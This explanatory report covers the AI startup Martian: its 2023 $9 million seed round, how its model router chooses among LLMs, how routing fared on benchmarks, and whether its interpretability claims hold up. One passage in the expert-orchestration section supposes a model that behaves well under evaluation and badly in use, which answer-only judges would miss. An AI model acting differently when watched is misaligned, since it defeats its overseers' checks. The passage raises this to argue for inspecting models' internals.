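# Martian's 2023 seed round: model routing, the interpretability pitch and the later funding of research

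## The company, the investors and the terms of the round

Martian is a San Francisco startup that sells software for choosing among AI models and also studies how they work. On 15 November 2023 it announced that it had raised $9 million from the venture capital firms NEA (New Enterprise Associates), Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst. In the announcement, which Prosus published as *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023), the company also introduced its first product, the Model Router, and said it was coming out of "stealth", a startup term for working without publicity.

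A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and answers prompts in text. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known one on sale in late 2023. Martian put its price at 30 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 900 times that of DeciCoder, a small model for writing code. Many prompts do not need such an expensive model. A model router is software that picks an LLM to answer each prompt, so a request to tidy up a list of dates might go to a cheap model and a difficult legal question to GPT-4. Routers are useful only when there are several models worth choosing between. In IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs*, the researcher Mikhail Yurochkin recalls that users had few options while ChatGPT was the only good model, but could later weigh price, performance and other goals.

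Martian's customers were programmers at other companies, who used the router through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Martian said on its home page that they could switch to the router by changing one line of code. It also promised to redirect requests automatically when a model's provider had an outage.

A router could work without anyone looking inside a model, by recording which model does well on which kind of prompt. Martian claimed to do more, which is why the round interests people outside the software industry. It said that its router rested on "model mapping", its own technique for converting a model into a simpler form, and called the product the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability is the study of how AI models produce their outputs, and mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the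 computations inside it.

Martian raised the $9 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares in a startup, usually before the company has large revenue. The investors bought part of the whole business, router and research together, rather than funding research as a foundation would with a grant. They would make money only if the company became worth more, so they had to believe that the whole business would grow.

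### The founders and their company

Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, Martian's co-chief executives, met in 2020 at the University of Pennsylvania, where both did AI research. They said so in *Martian, Joint Interview with Co-CEOs Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay*, which the startup-funding news site FinSMEs ran on the day of the announcement. They also said they had founded and "exited" natural language processing (NLP) companies in the 2010s. According to the announcement, they sold those companies. Ginsberg's 2023 profile on the funding tracker Founder Lodge lists two earlier companies, both with revenue, but only one successful exit. Neither founder named the companies or gave a sale price in these statements.

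Martian's announcement dated the founders' LLM work at the university from 2020, but other accounts stretched their research record somewhat. Aaron Jacobson, the NEA partner behind the investment, credited them with peer-reviewed research since 2016. Maginative's *Martian Emerges from Stealth with $9M Seed Funding* dates their study of the interpretability of large language models from 2016, a year before Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and its rivals. The 2020 date is safer. Their work that year also extended beyond interpretability. In early 2024 the founders told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that it had included research into using several models together in working systems, which is close to routing.

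"Stealth" was also a loose description, because Martian had posted a demonstration of its router on 26 March 2023, within two weeks of GPT-4's release. The founders call it the first public model router. The beta version opened on 18 December, a month after the funding news. In between, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had five people and described it as one of the earliest in a group of startups that steer customers' simpler tasks to cheaper models. The founders went further, claiming that they had invented model routing and were first to market.

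Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, doubted that the market was as open as the founders suggested. He told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that many large companies had already built in-house systems for deciding which LLM should take a request (*Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology*, 2023). An outside supplier could save them the daily work of testing new models, he said, but only if they trusted its choices over their own research. He thought Martian might struggle to win that trust, though the service would find some buyers.

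### What the investors said they were backing

All the firms except Carya supplied a statement for the announcement of the round, making three of the four. Jacobson of NEA said that effort put into AI would be wasted if the result was "unwieldy, cost-prohibitive and uncharted" for businesses and ordinary users, and that Martian would open the technology to both. Javier Valverde of Prosus Ventures, the investment arm of a large consumer internet group, said developers had to decide which LLM to build on and expected that question to grow. Valverde also ranked the founders among the best the firm had met in AI anywhere. Quentin Clark, a managing director of General Catalyst, described Martian as one of a class of specialised developer platforms that businesses would need to pick models, control costs and govern the use of new models.

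Safety does not come up in any of the three, and interpretability hardly does. Jacobson's "uncharted" might allude to interpretability, but Clark's "governing" refers to a company's control over which models its staff use. The nearest thing to an endorsement of the research is a line in NEA's online portfolio, where the firm describes Martian as building tools "by understanding the algorithms underlying intelligence" and gives the benefit as saving developers time and money.

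The founders described the company very differently from the investors. In Martian's profile on Founder Lodge, dated the day after the announcement, they do not mention routing. They say the company is solving "the largest problem in AI" by looking inside models to make them safe, and they promise a transparent alternative to the transformer that would one day support guarantees such as "this AI will not end humanity". They present greater speed and lower cost as side benefits.

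The investors' quotations may not reflect all their reasons for investing. A startup's publicist collects such quotations for an announcement meant to win customers, and customers in November 2023 were worried about their GPT-4 bills. Jacobson, Valverde and Clark may well have discussed interpretability at length in private, and Jacobson did praise the founders' research. But while the public record is good evidence that the four firms saw a product developers would pay for, it contains no sign that any of them invested because of what the research might do for safety.

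### Who led, and whether there was a second round

Accounts differ on who led the round. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms and often puts in the most money, so knowing who led helps show whose view of the company counted. Martian's announcement listed the four firms without naming a lead. SiliconANGLE wrote that all four had led, which looks like a careless paraphrase of that list. Maginative named only NEA, as did a banner on Martian's home page that read "$9M in funding led by NEA". Palazzolo's article for The Information named NEA and Prosus Ventures as co-leads, though its headline mentioned only NEA. Every account that names a lead includes NEA, and the company's own banner confirms that NEA led. Prosus may have formally shared the lead, or Palazzolo's source may have overstated its role.

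In September 2024, the consulting firm Accenture announced that its venture arm had invested in Martian. Accenture planned to build the router into its "switchboard", a service that helps clients test and deploy LLMs. The switchboard already helped clients select models, and Upadhyay explained in VentureBeat's *Why Accenture and Martian see model routing as key to enterprise AI* that Martian would add an automatic choice for each query. Accenture's reasons resembled those of the earlier investors. Its chief AI officer, Lan Guan, talked about clients who wanted the benefits of generative AI "in a responsible way" that took account of their requirements, performance and cost. Martian did not mention interpretability in its description of itself at the end of the announcement, although Upadhyay was still telling VentureBeat that the company's approach was to understand what goes on inside models.

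Accenture did not disclose the terms, but on 17 September FinSMEs' *Martian Raises $9M in Funding* (2024) listed a $9 million round led by NEA, with Prosus, Carya, General Catalyst and Accenture Ventures taking part. Databases that collect such items automatically could then count the money twice. Extruct's *Martian Analysis* does so, recording two seed rounds of $9 million, ten months apart, for a total of $18 million.

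The evidence strongly suggests that Martian raised only one $9 million seed round, in 2023, and later received one investment of unknown size from Accenture. The same four firms are unlikely to have invested exactly the same sum again, and even less likely to have called it another seed round. In the Accenture statement, Martian described its backing as $9 million from NEA, General Catalyst, Carya and Prosus, and mentioned no further money from them. FinSMEs seems to have mistaken this background for news and added Accenture's name to it.

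Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for Martian raising $3M in October 2022* lists an earlier round of $3 million from a group led by Race Capital, which would bring the total to $12 million. The timing is possible, since startups often raise a small sum a year before a larger one, and Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, dates Martian's founding to 2022. But Martian and its investors did not mention such a round in 2023, and the entry may concern another company of the same name. Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for Martian raising $9M in November 2023* adds seven individuals to the investors in the $9 million round. This is plausible, since companies often leave small investments out of announcements, but it is also unconfirmed.

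### What the company kept private, and what came later

Martian did not publish its valuation, the size of the stake it sold or the amount each investor put in. Either of the first two figures would reveal the other, because the new investors' share equals the money they put in divided by the company's value immediately after the investment. For example, $9 million would have bought a fifth of Martian at a value of $45 million, or a tenth at $90 million. Without either figure, outsiders cannot tell how highly the investors valued the company or how much control the founders gave up over the balance between product and research.

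Martian made no formal statement in its announcement about how it would use the money. FinSMEs (2023) reported that the company would spend it on expansion and on hiring senior machine-learning and backend engineers, apparently based on a line near the end of the announcement about two open positions. In their interview with FinSMEs, the founders said they would improve the routing product, reach more customers, and deepen their understanding of models' inner workings. They mentioned research last and gave no budget for it. The $9 million came to $1.8 million for each of the company's five people, enough to fund a good deal of hiring for either the product or research.

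As of December 2026, Martian had no publicly known later round or valuation. Forge has no share price or round details for the company. Martian has since changed how it describes itself. A later version of its home page, *Understanding Intelligence*, presents it as a team of researchers who left the big AI laboratories to study machine intelligence, and who sell products because research on the most advanced models needs enormous computing power. The page has no information about who funds the work in the meantime. Martian also offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research, equal to one-ninth of the only financing whose size it has confirmed.

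Investors remained interested in routing in those years. OpenRouter, which like Martian released its product in 2023, gives customers a single point of access to hundreds of models. It raised $113 million in May 2026 in a round led by CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenRouter raises $113M to bring order to enterprise AI inference routing* (2026). Three months later, Goldman (2026), in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, reported that Stripe, the payments company, was in talks to buy OpenRouter at a valuation of up to $10 billion. Goldman's article, written for Fortune, covers about ten companies that sell routers or were building them, but does not include Martian.

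## How the router chooses a model, and how well routing has tested

Martian's public description of its commercial router is brief. According to Martian's *How The Router Works*, model mapping lets the company predict how well a model will do on a request without running the model. In March 2024, Martian staff, including Upadhyay, and researchers from UC Berkeley and UC San Diego published a benchmark for routers and described more fully how a router can use such predictions.

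### The scoring rule

Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, give every available model a score for each prompt and send the prompt to the highest scorer. Their rule is:

score = λ × predicted quality − cost

Quality runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a perfect one. The customer's willingness to pay is λ (lambda). If costs are in cents and λ is 100, the customer will pay up to one cent for each extra percentage point of quality.

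Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per prompt and an expensive one costs 30. On an easy prompt, the router predicts a quality of 0.90 for the cheap model and 0.95 for the expensive one. Their scores are 89 and 65, so the cheap model gets the job. On a hard prompt the predictions are 0.30 and 0.90, the scores are 29 and 60, and the expensive model wins. If the predictions are right, the alternatives compare as follows:

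| Way of choosing | Average quality | Average cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model for both prompts | 0.60 | 1 |
| Expensive model for both prompts | 0.925 | 30 |
| Random half-and-half mix | 0.7625 | 15.5 |
| Router | 0.90 | 15.5 |

The router nearly halves the bill but slightly lowers quality. It cannot beat the expensive model on quality here, because that model is better on both prompts. If the cheap model had scored 0.97 on the easy prompt, routing would have averaged 0.935 and beaten both models. So a router can outperform GPT-4 only if other models sometimes give better answers and the router can predict when they will.

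Customers can change the balance between cost and quality by adjusting λ. In the original example, the router would choose the expensive model for the easy prompt only if λ were above 580, and would choose the cheaper model even for the hard prompt if λ were below about 48. Bad predictions do more harm than a badly chosen λ. If they led the router to send the easy prompt to the expensive model and the hard prompt to the cheaper one, it would still spend 15.5 cents on average, but quality would be 0.625, which is worse than choosing at random.

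Hu and colleagues tried two simple ways of predicting quality. Both start by turning the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar past prompts (40 in the best version) and averages how well each model did on them. The other method feeds the embedding to a small neural network trained on the same kind of examples to estimate each model's quality. Neither method runs any of the candidate models before choosing one.

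A cascade instead runs the models one at a time, starting with the cheapest. A "judge", usually another program, scores each answer, and the cascade moves up to the next model until a score is high enough or the budget runs out. In the example above, the hard prompt would cost 31 cents instead of 30, because the customer also pays for the failed attempt, and the answer would take longer to arrive. The judge can also pass a bad answer, or reject a good one and make the customer pay for an unnecessary, more expensive replacement.

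### What RouterBench found

To test these methods, Hu and colleagues collected 405,467 outputs from 11 models on eight datasets, along with the cost and quality of each. The tasks include school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Anyone with a new router can look up the cost and quality of its choices without paying to run the models again. The researchers split each dataset at random, using 70% to train the two predictors and 30% to test them.

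Hu and colleagues compared the results with two hypothetical routers. The Zero router mixes models at random in the best proportions for a given budget, without reading the prompt, like the half-and-half mix in the example. A router that cannot beat it gains nothing from reading prompts. The Oracle router chooses with hindsight, always picking the cheapest of the models that answered best. To compare routers across budgets, they averaged each router's quality over a range of costs. In the example, the average from 1 to 30 cents would be 0.76 for random mixing and 0.83 for the router.

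Both predictors matched the best single model at similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat the Zero router. They did better than it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. They were about level with it on two other datasets and did worse on a science test and a programming test.

The prices help explain why random mixing was so hard to beat. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for sentences, the open model Yi 34B got 93.1% right for $1.94, while GPT-4 got 92.3% right for $24.29. A company with only that kind of work could cut its bill by a factor of 12 by switching to Yi, without using a router. Choosing a model for each prompt is worthwhile only when it beats the best single model or the best random mix.

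The Oracle did far better than any real router. On MMLU it reached 95.7%, against GPT-4's 82.8%, at about 7% of GPT-4's cost. Hu and colleagues took the gap as a sign of how much routers could improve, but some of it is luck that no router could exploit. Winogrande questions have two possible answers, and several of the models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give, yet the Oracle scored 100%. If 11 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right on more than 99.9% of the questions, but a router could not predict which.

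Cascades looked more promising. On general knowledge, programming and mathematics, they clearly beat both the Zero router and every single model when the judge erred at most 10% of the time. Their performance fell quickly once the error rate passed 20%. Hu and colleagues simulated the judge by giving the cascade the correct marks and flipping a chosen share of them, so their results are an upper limit for a real judge of a given accuracy. Building a judge that accurate is a separate problem, and checking the answer to a hard question can be almost as difficult as producing it.

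The best result for the simple predictors came from 800 queries that the researchers collected from one of Martian's clients, a search company. Every router clearly beat the Zero router on these queries. The wording of a query often showed whether it needed internet access, and the predictors learned to send queries containing words such as "2024" to models that had it, and others to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The test portion contained only about 240 queries, all from one company, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work.

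Later research found a weakness in the nearest-neighbour method. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) found that nearest-neighbour routers often switched models when a prompt was changed in ways that kept its meaning, such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases. The paper also found that four models captured most of the variety in RouterBench's collection, so a router with many more to choose from may have few additional strengths to draw on.

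### Martian's claims for its own router

RouterBench did not test Martian's commercial router, and the company's claims for that product were much stronger. In the announcement Prosus published, Ginsberg said the router had outperformed GPT-4 on openai/evals, OpenAI's public collection of tests. The founders told FinSMEs that the router did as well as or better than GPT-4 on more than 88% of the tasks, and that it cost 20% less on average even though they had set it to maximise accuracy. They also said some customers had cut their costs by a factor of about 12.

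The 88% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties. A router that sent every prompt to GPT-4 would do "as well or better" on 100% of tasks. The 20% saving suggests that Martian's router sent a good share of prompts to other models, which makes the result more meaningful. But it may have done worse than GPT-4 on up to 12% of tasks, and the founders did not say how large its wins and losses were.

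Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, a third-party summary of the company's launch post, gives a higher figure. It reports that the router outperformed GPT-4 on 91.8% of tasks and doesn't mention ties. Martian's documentation repeats the 20% saving but gives no percentage of tasks. The founders' figure of "more than 88%", which includes ties, is safer because it comes from them directly, and a short summary could easily have left out the qualification about ties.

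The 12-fold saving is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the router chooses models well, because the founders did not say which models those customers had used before or whether the quality of the answers changed. The HellaSwag prices show that a company that had been sending everything to GPT-4 could have saved as much by moving simple work to one cheaper model.

Martian's *Benchmarking The Router* describes a tool that lets customers test the router on their own requests. The router runs in the background while the customer's existing model continues to answer, and the customer then gets a report comparing quality, speed and cost. This report would be much better evidence for a buyer than results on openai/evals. Martian warns on the same page that a first test may give poor results, because the router has not yet adapted to the customer's application.

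That warning fits what other researchers found. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The routers did about as well as random routing on MMLU, whose questions are very different from those in the training data. After the researchers added roughly 1,500 labelled MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, the routers could close half the performance gap between a weak model and GPT-4 with about 20% fewer calls to GPT-4 than random routing needed.

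The same project produced an outside test of Martian's product. *RouteLLM* (2024), a blog post from LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, compared the project's free routers with those of Martian and another company, Unify AI. On MT Bench, a small set of open-ended questions, the free routers matched their performance at over 40% lower cost. LMSYS was promoting its own software, and of the tests it used, MT Bench most closely resembles Chatbot Arena, which favours routers trained on Arena votes. The comparison also used only one strong model and one weak one at a time, so it did not test how well Martian's router chose from a larger set. Even so, the result counts against the founders' claim to FinSMEs that their understanding of models let them route more effectively than rivals could.

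### Who was first

The best evidence for the founders' claim to have invented model routing is their demonstration of March 2023. It came several weeks before Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published their May 2023 paper on FrugalGPT, a cascade that Hu and colleagues call "inaugural" for its type. But Martian did not announce its product, the Model Router, until six months after that paper.

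aiXplain has an older claim to model routing. Butcher (2026), in *Nvidia has a pre-alpha for AI model routing*, cites the company's release notes from November 2022, which introduced AutoMode, a product that sent each input to the system expected to do best on a chosen measure of quality. AutoMode at first covered areas such as speech recognition and machine translation rather than general-purpose LLMs, but the principle was the same. So although Martian may well have shown the first public router for general-purpose LLMs, it did not invent the idea of routing between AI models.

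Martian went further on its home page in 2024, claiming that only it could route to the best model without running all the others first. RouterBench undercuts this claim, even though Upadhyay is one of its authors. Hu and colleagues cite several papers from 2023 that predict which model will do best, and say that one of them, co-written by the IBM researcher Mikhail Yurochkin, inspired their own predictors.

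### Later benchmarks

More recent tests cover many more routers, though not Martian's. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 12 systems on 8,400 questions, using a score that combined accuracy and cost, with most of the weight on accuracy. MIRT-BERT, a research system, came first with 67.3 points, just ahead of Microsoft's Azure router with 66.4. The startup Not Diamond's router scored 59.4. RouterBench's two predictors were near the bottom, with 57.8 for the neural network and 55.8 for nearest neighbours. However, each router chose from its own set of models, and RouterBench's set was old by then, so the ranking partly reflects the models each router had.

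*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely fixed this problem by giving almost all the routers the same models within each test. It covered 33 models, 21 datasets and 10 routing methods, with separate tests for small models and leading ones. The results confirm that models have different strengths. GPT-5 had the best average accuracy among the leading models, but it solved only 15.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34.6%. On short factual questions, the open model Qwen3-235B scored 53.8% to GPT-5's 47.9%, at less than 1% of the cost.

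Several routers failed to turn these differences into better results. The best methods improved on GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but others did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. FrugalGPT, which needed a real judge in this test, struggled to save money without losing accuracy, a risk that RouterBench's simulations had indicated. OpenRouter's automatic router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was among the models it could choose. Li and colleagues could not control which models OpenRouter used, so that comparison is less fair than the others.

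Avengers-Pro, the most successful method for balancing accuracy and cost, was also simple. It sorts prompts into 64 groups by similarity and favours the models that have done well in each group. Avengers-Pro and the benchmark share some authors, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful. Among the small models, the leading methods performed about equally well, and not much differently from a rule that assigned one model to each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or programming, rather than from subtle judgements about individual prompts.

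The routers still fell well short of the Oracle, mostly on questions that few models could answer. On about 12% of the questions in the small-model test, no more than three of the 20 models were right. Two of the best routers answered only about a quarter of these correctly, but picking a model at random would succeed at most 15% of the time. Some of the rare correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so even an excellent router would not close the gap completely.

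### Demand in 2026

Demand for routing boomed despite these mixed results. Goldman attributed the boom to AI agents, programs that can work on a task for hours and call a model repeatedly. In a survey Goldman cites, 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI expense had materially changed a business decision in the past year. Companies told Goldman that routing could cut their model costs by up to 30%, close to the best saving in LLMRouterBench and far below Martian's 12-fold figure.

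Customers could save more if they accepted worse answers. Butcher reports that LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, cut model costs by 74% in a test of Nvidia's router, but accuracy fell by six percentage points. Tomás Hernando Kofman, Not Diamond's chief executive, told Goldman that small models sometimes take longer to do the same work, which can make the wrong choice expensive.

The biggest deal in the market came in August, when Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, as *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reported. OpenRouter had 8 million users in May, even though its automatic router had done poorly in LLMRouterBench a few months earlier. Customers can choose models themselves instead of using the automatic router. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Goldman that the hard part of the business was working with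 model providers, monitoring thousands of connections and responding quickly to outages. None of that work depends on predicting which model will give the best answer. New companies were still entering the market in October, when *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) reported on the startup TrustedRouter.

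## Model mapping and whether the router depended on it

Unlike OpenRouter, Martian put prediction at the centre of its business, because the founders thought it tied the router's sales to interpretability research. Their argument, pieced together from the announcement that Prosus published and their interview with Cerebral Valley a few months later, runs like this:

1. To route well, a company must predict how each model will do on a prompt without running it.
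2. The better the company understands the models, the better it can predict.
3. Model mapping provides that understanding.
4. So a company that sells routing has a commercial reason to pay for interpretability research, and the research improves the product that pays for it.

Ginsberg said in the announcement that "routing between models is fundamentally about understanding how they work". In the interview, the founders said that the biggest AI companies sell capable models and so spend most of their billions on making models more capable. They said Martian would instead be "a company whose core product gets better the more you understand models".

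The founders also said that nobody else would do this research if Martian didn't. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained very large interpretability tools on their own models, as Martian acknowledged in December 2025. The founders' weaker claim, that such companies spend far more on capability than on understanding, is much easier to believe.

The router was also supposed to be a first step toward Martian's mission, which Cerebral Valley gave as building a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. The founders used the analogy of a sorting program that sometimes fails, whose users can see only its inputs, its outputs and the kind of chip it runs on. Users could reword the inputs or patch particular errors, but they couldn't find the bug. Martian had hired a researcher, Ben, who left a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania to work on extracting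 features and algorithms from transformers. The founders said his work would improve routing in the short term and eventually let them "decompile transformers into fully transparent code".

### What model mapping is

In the announcement, Martian's example of converting a model into a simpler form was to turn "numbers in matrices" into "human-readable programs".

For example, a toy network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, add them, subtract 1.5, and output 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. The result is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so a readable version of the network is the rule "output 1 if both inputs are 1", which an engineer can check or change.

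A router needs much less. Suppose customers want to know whether the two inputs are equal. The network is right in three of the four cases and wrong when both inputs are 0. A table of those results is also a simplified form of the network, and anyone could compile it by trying all four cases, without knowing about the addition or the 1.5. Nobody can try every possible prompt on an LLM, so a router has to guess how a model will do on new prompts from how it did on past ones. A readable program might show in advance where the model would fail.

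In its documentation, Martian defined mapping as "converting models into a new format while preserving the properties we care about", which is broad enough to cover both the program and the table. For the router, the property was how well a model would do on a request. On its 2024 home page, Martian called the router the first tool built on the method and listed turning transformers into readable programs among the applications it was still developing. So the router on sale did not use the kind of conversion that the announcement gave as its example, and probably used something closer to the table.

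Martian also described the method in terms of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. According to Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, a summary of a Martian blog post, the company proposed to use functors to convert neural networks into programs that people could verify. Katharos' *The Mathematics of Functors*, part of the documentation for a programming library, defines a functor as a mapping between categories that preserves structure. A category has objects and arrows between them, and two arrows that meet end to end combine into one. A functor F must keep those combinations intact:

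F(g after f) = F(g) after F(f)

Suppose one layer of a network, f, doubles a number and the next layer, g, adds three. If F translates the layers as "double" and "add three", it must translate the pair as "double, then add three", which turns 5 into 13. Translating the pair as "add three, then double" would break the rule, because that turns 5 into 16. If researchers could find such a mapping for a large network, they could translate the network piece by piece and know that the translated pieces fitted together.

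A translation can satisfy the rule and still be uninformative. For example, a functor can send every layer to "do nothing", which satisfies the equation but discards all information about what the layers do. The value of a mapping therefore depends on which properties it keeps, and Martian's definition does not specify them.

Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability* summarises a longer post in which Martian proposed relying on relationships in data rather than on a model's internal details. Martian's example was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers it computes while answering) as a combination of a few features, ideally with one meaning each. Sparse autoencoders still need those internal activations, so the example does not quite fit the proposal.

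Martian has published little else about the method. Plushcap counts about 3,000 words in the two blog posts, and the announcement and documentation add a few paragraphs. The company's pages and the summaries of the posts don't include an algorithm, an example of an LLM that Martian has converted into a program, or a comparison of the router with and without mapping. In December 2025, two years after the launch, Martian wrote that it was still "exploring" category theory as one of several possible foundations for deciding what counts as an explanation.

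### The black-box objection

Much of the evidence that routing can work without mechanistic interpretability comes from Martian's own researchers. In RouterBench, Hu and colleagues write that routing "treats each LLM as an input-output black box". They present this as an advantage because it keeps routers light and compatible with almost any model. Their own two predictors also treat models as black boxes.

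Martian could not look inside many of the models it routed between, which is an even stronger reason to doubt that its router depended on model mapping. Mechanistic interpretability needs a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations. OpenAI and Anthropic kept both private for GPT-4 and Claude and sold customers only the answers. Yet the founders told Cerebral Valley that they had seen large gains from routing among those two companies' models alone. Martian did not have these models' weight matrices, so it could not have turned them into programs. At most, it could have studied open models and applied general lessons to the closed ones.

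Martian's later writing is consistent with a router that didn't depend on mechanistic interpretability. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Martian and outside researchers, proposes choosing models by "what models do well rather than how they work internally". Upadhyay is an author of this paper too. In December 2025, Martian set out the sceptic's case against interpretability, including the complaint that the field had produced few tools engineers rely on. A router that ran on mechanistic interpretability would have been an obvious counterexample, but Martian did not offer its router as one.

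The claim to be the "first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability" is therefore unsupported, and it is probably false as a description of the 2023 router. There are several replies on Martian's behalf, each supporting a different part of the argument.

One defence is that predicting behaviour is itself a kind of interpretability, since someone who can forecast where GPT-4 will fail knows something about GPT-4. This justifies the step from model mapping to understanding only if "understanding" means little more than the ability to predict. A nearest-neighbour lookup would then qualify, and so would aiXplain's older AutoMode, so Martian would have to give up the word "first" as well as "mechanistic". Martian later drew the distinction itself, writing on its home page that theory "separates prediction from understanding".

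Martian may also have kept its best method secret. Companies often publish simple baselines and keep their commercial methods private. The founders told Cerebral Valley that interpretability research was "powering our model router today". If so, mapping could have improved the router's predictions even though RouterBench's predictors did not use it. The founders also described a data-retrieval task on which GPT-4 was about 70% accurate and their router reached 95% at an eightieth of the cost. They gave no result for a simple predictor on the same questions, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from mapping. The LMSYS test, in which free routers matched Martian's at lower cost, is some evidence against a powerful secret method.

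Martian gave a better defence of the link between understanding and prediction in its December 2025 post, arguing that explanations generalise to new situations and mere predictions often don't. Routers that learn from past results do struggle with unfamiliar prompts, as the RouteLLM project's did on MMLU. A company that knew why a model fails could plausibly foresee failures on prompts unlike any it had seen, but cheaper remedies exist. A small batch of extra training questions fixed much of RouteLLM's problem, and Quirke and colleagues cite a router that predicted the performance of models absent from its training data. A routing company has a commercial reason to fund interpretability only if the research improves predictions more than spending the same money on examples would.

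Finally, router revenue could still pay for interpretability research that the product doesn't use. But that wouldn't support the founders' claim that Martian had better incentives than the big AI companies, which can also choose to spend their revenue on interpretability. By the founders' own reasoning, companies put most of their resources into whatever improves their core product, which for a black-box router means test data, speed and reliability. Customers worried about their AI bills would be unlikely to push for more, and Goldman notes that some companies set the routing rules by hand. Interpretability research at a company selling a black-box router would depend on how much the founders cared about it and how long the investors tolerated it.

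### The safety case for expert orchestration

Quirke and colleagues argue for a form of routing, which they call "expert orchestration", that does not need model mapping. "Judges" score models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias, and routers use the scores to choose among an approved set of models. A user with a legal question could ask for legal soundness above all, and the router would favour models that score well on it. The judges currently base their scores on models' answers, so they too can treat the models as black boxes.

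The paper's safety argument starts with the market. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and users tend to settle on a single chatbot for everything, so makers of specialised models struggle to find customers. Quirke and colleagues think competition for such a large prize tempts the leaders to test too little and under-report risks. A router could let a small developer win business by being best at one thing. The founders had likewise told Cerebral Valley that they hoped for many small, specialised "tool AIs" instead of one dominant model.

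Routing could also limit how much any one model controls. In the paper's example, one model plans a project, "supervisor" models review the plan, others estimate the resources, and several more carry out the steps. Each handover is a chance to check the work, and the operator can replace a model it no longer trusts.

Quirke and colleagues rely partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, for the judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five judges it is right about 94% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, adding more leaves the majority's accuracy at 80%. Quirke and colleagues concede that many specialised models will be derived from the same large ones. Judges built that way could easily make the same mistakes, and the companies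 that trained the original models would keep much of their power.

Judges that see only answers would also give good scores to a model that behaves well under evaluation and badly in use. Catching such a model is one of the main reasons for wanting to look inside models. Expert orchestration would make it easier to replace a model after someone noticed a problem, but it would do less to reveal a problem that did not show in the model's answers.

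Quirke and colleagues answer the objection that using many models adds delay and cost by arguing that small specialists will look increasingly efficient as the leading models grow. Others object that general models with access to tools are already good enough, and they reply that specialists consistently do better in high-stakes or knowledge-intensive fields. "Consistently" is hard to reconcile with the benchmarks, where several routers that could choose specialists did worse than GPT-5 alone. Quirke and colleagues accept that their account of corporate incentives is too simple for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures allow or require them to weigh public benefit against profit.

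The most serious objection is that orchestration could itself become concentrated, which the paper raises but doesn't answer. Mills describes routing as turning models into "interchangeable commodities", which would weaken the companies that make them. Much of their power would then pass to whoever runs the router and decides which models get the work. The founders liked to call Martian a "Google for LLMs", and Google's power is highly concentrated. Martian also had a stake in the answer. A version of its home page from around the start of 2026 offered both a router and an "LLM Judge", so the same company would both score the models and send them customers.

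Quirke and colleagues conclude that their approach could produce artificial general intelligence sooner than general models would, unless such intelligence emerges suddenly from a single system. They also write that the approach allows safeguards now against extinction-level threats, but an earlier arrival would leave less time to get those safeguards right.

### Goodfire's more direct approach

Goodfire, another San Francisco startup, sells interpretability itself. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first round nine months after Martian's. Goodfire planned to sell tools for finding out why a model misbehaves and for editing it from the inside. It also claimed to be first, in its case to apply interpretability research to the practical understanding and editing of models' behaviour. Nnamdi Iregbulem, a partner at the lead investor, Lightspeed, called interpretability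 "a crucial building block in AI". In Martian's announcement, no investor said anything similar about interpretability.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in its second round, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports a third round in February 2026 that valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million, 23 times Martian's seed round.

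Goodfire's work depends on access to models' internals. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes using interpretability to guide an LLM's training, which halved the model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Goodfire also found a new class of possible indicators of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente. Goodfire would have no product without interpretability, whereas Martian could have replaced its predictor with a nearest-neighbour lookup and still had a router to sell.

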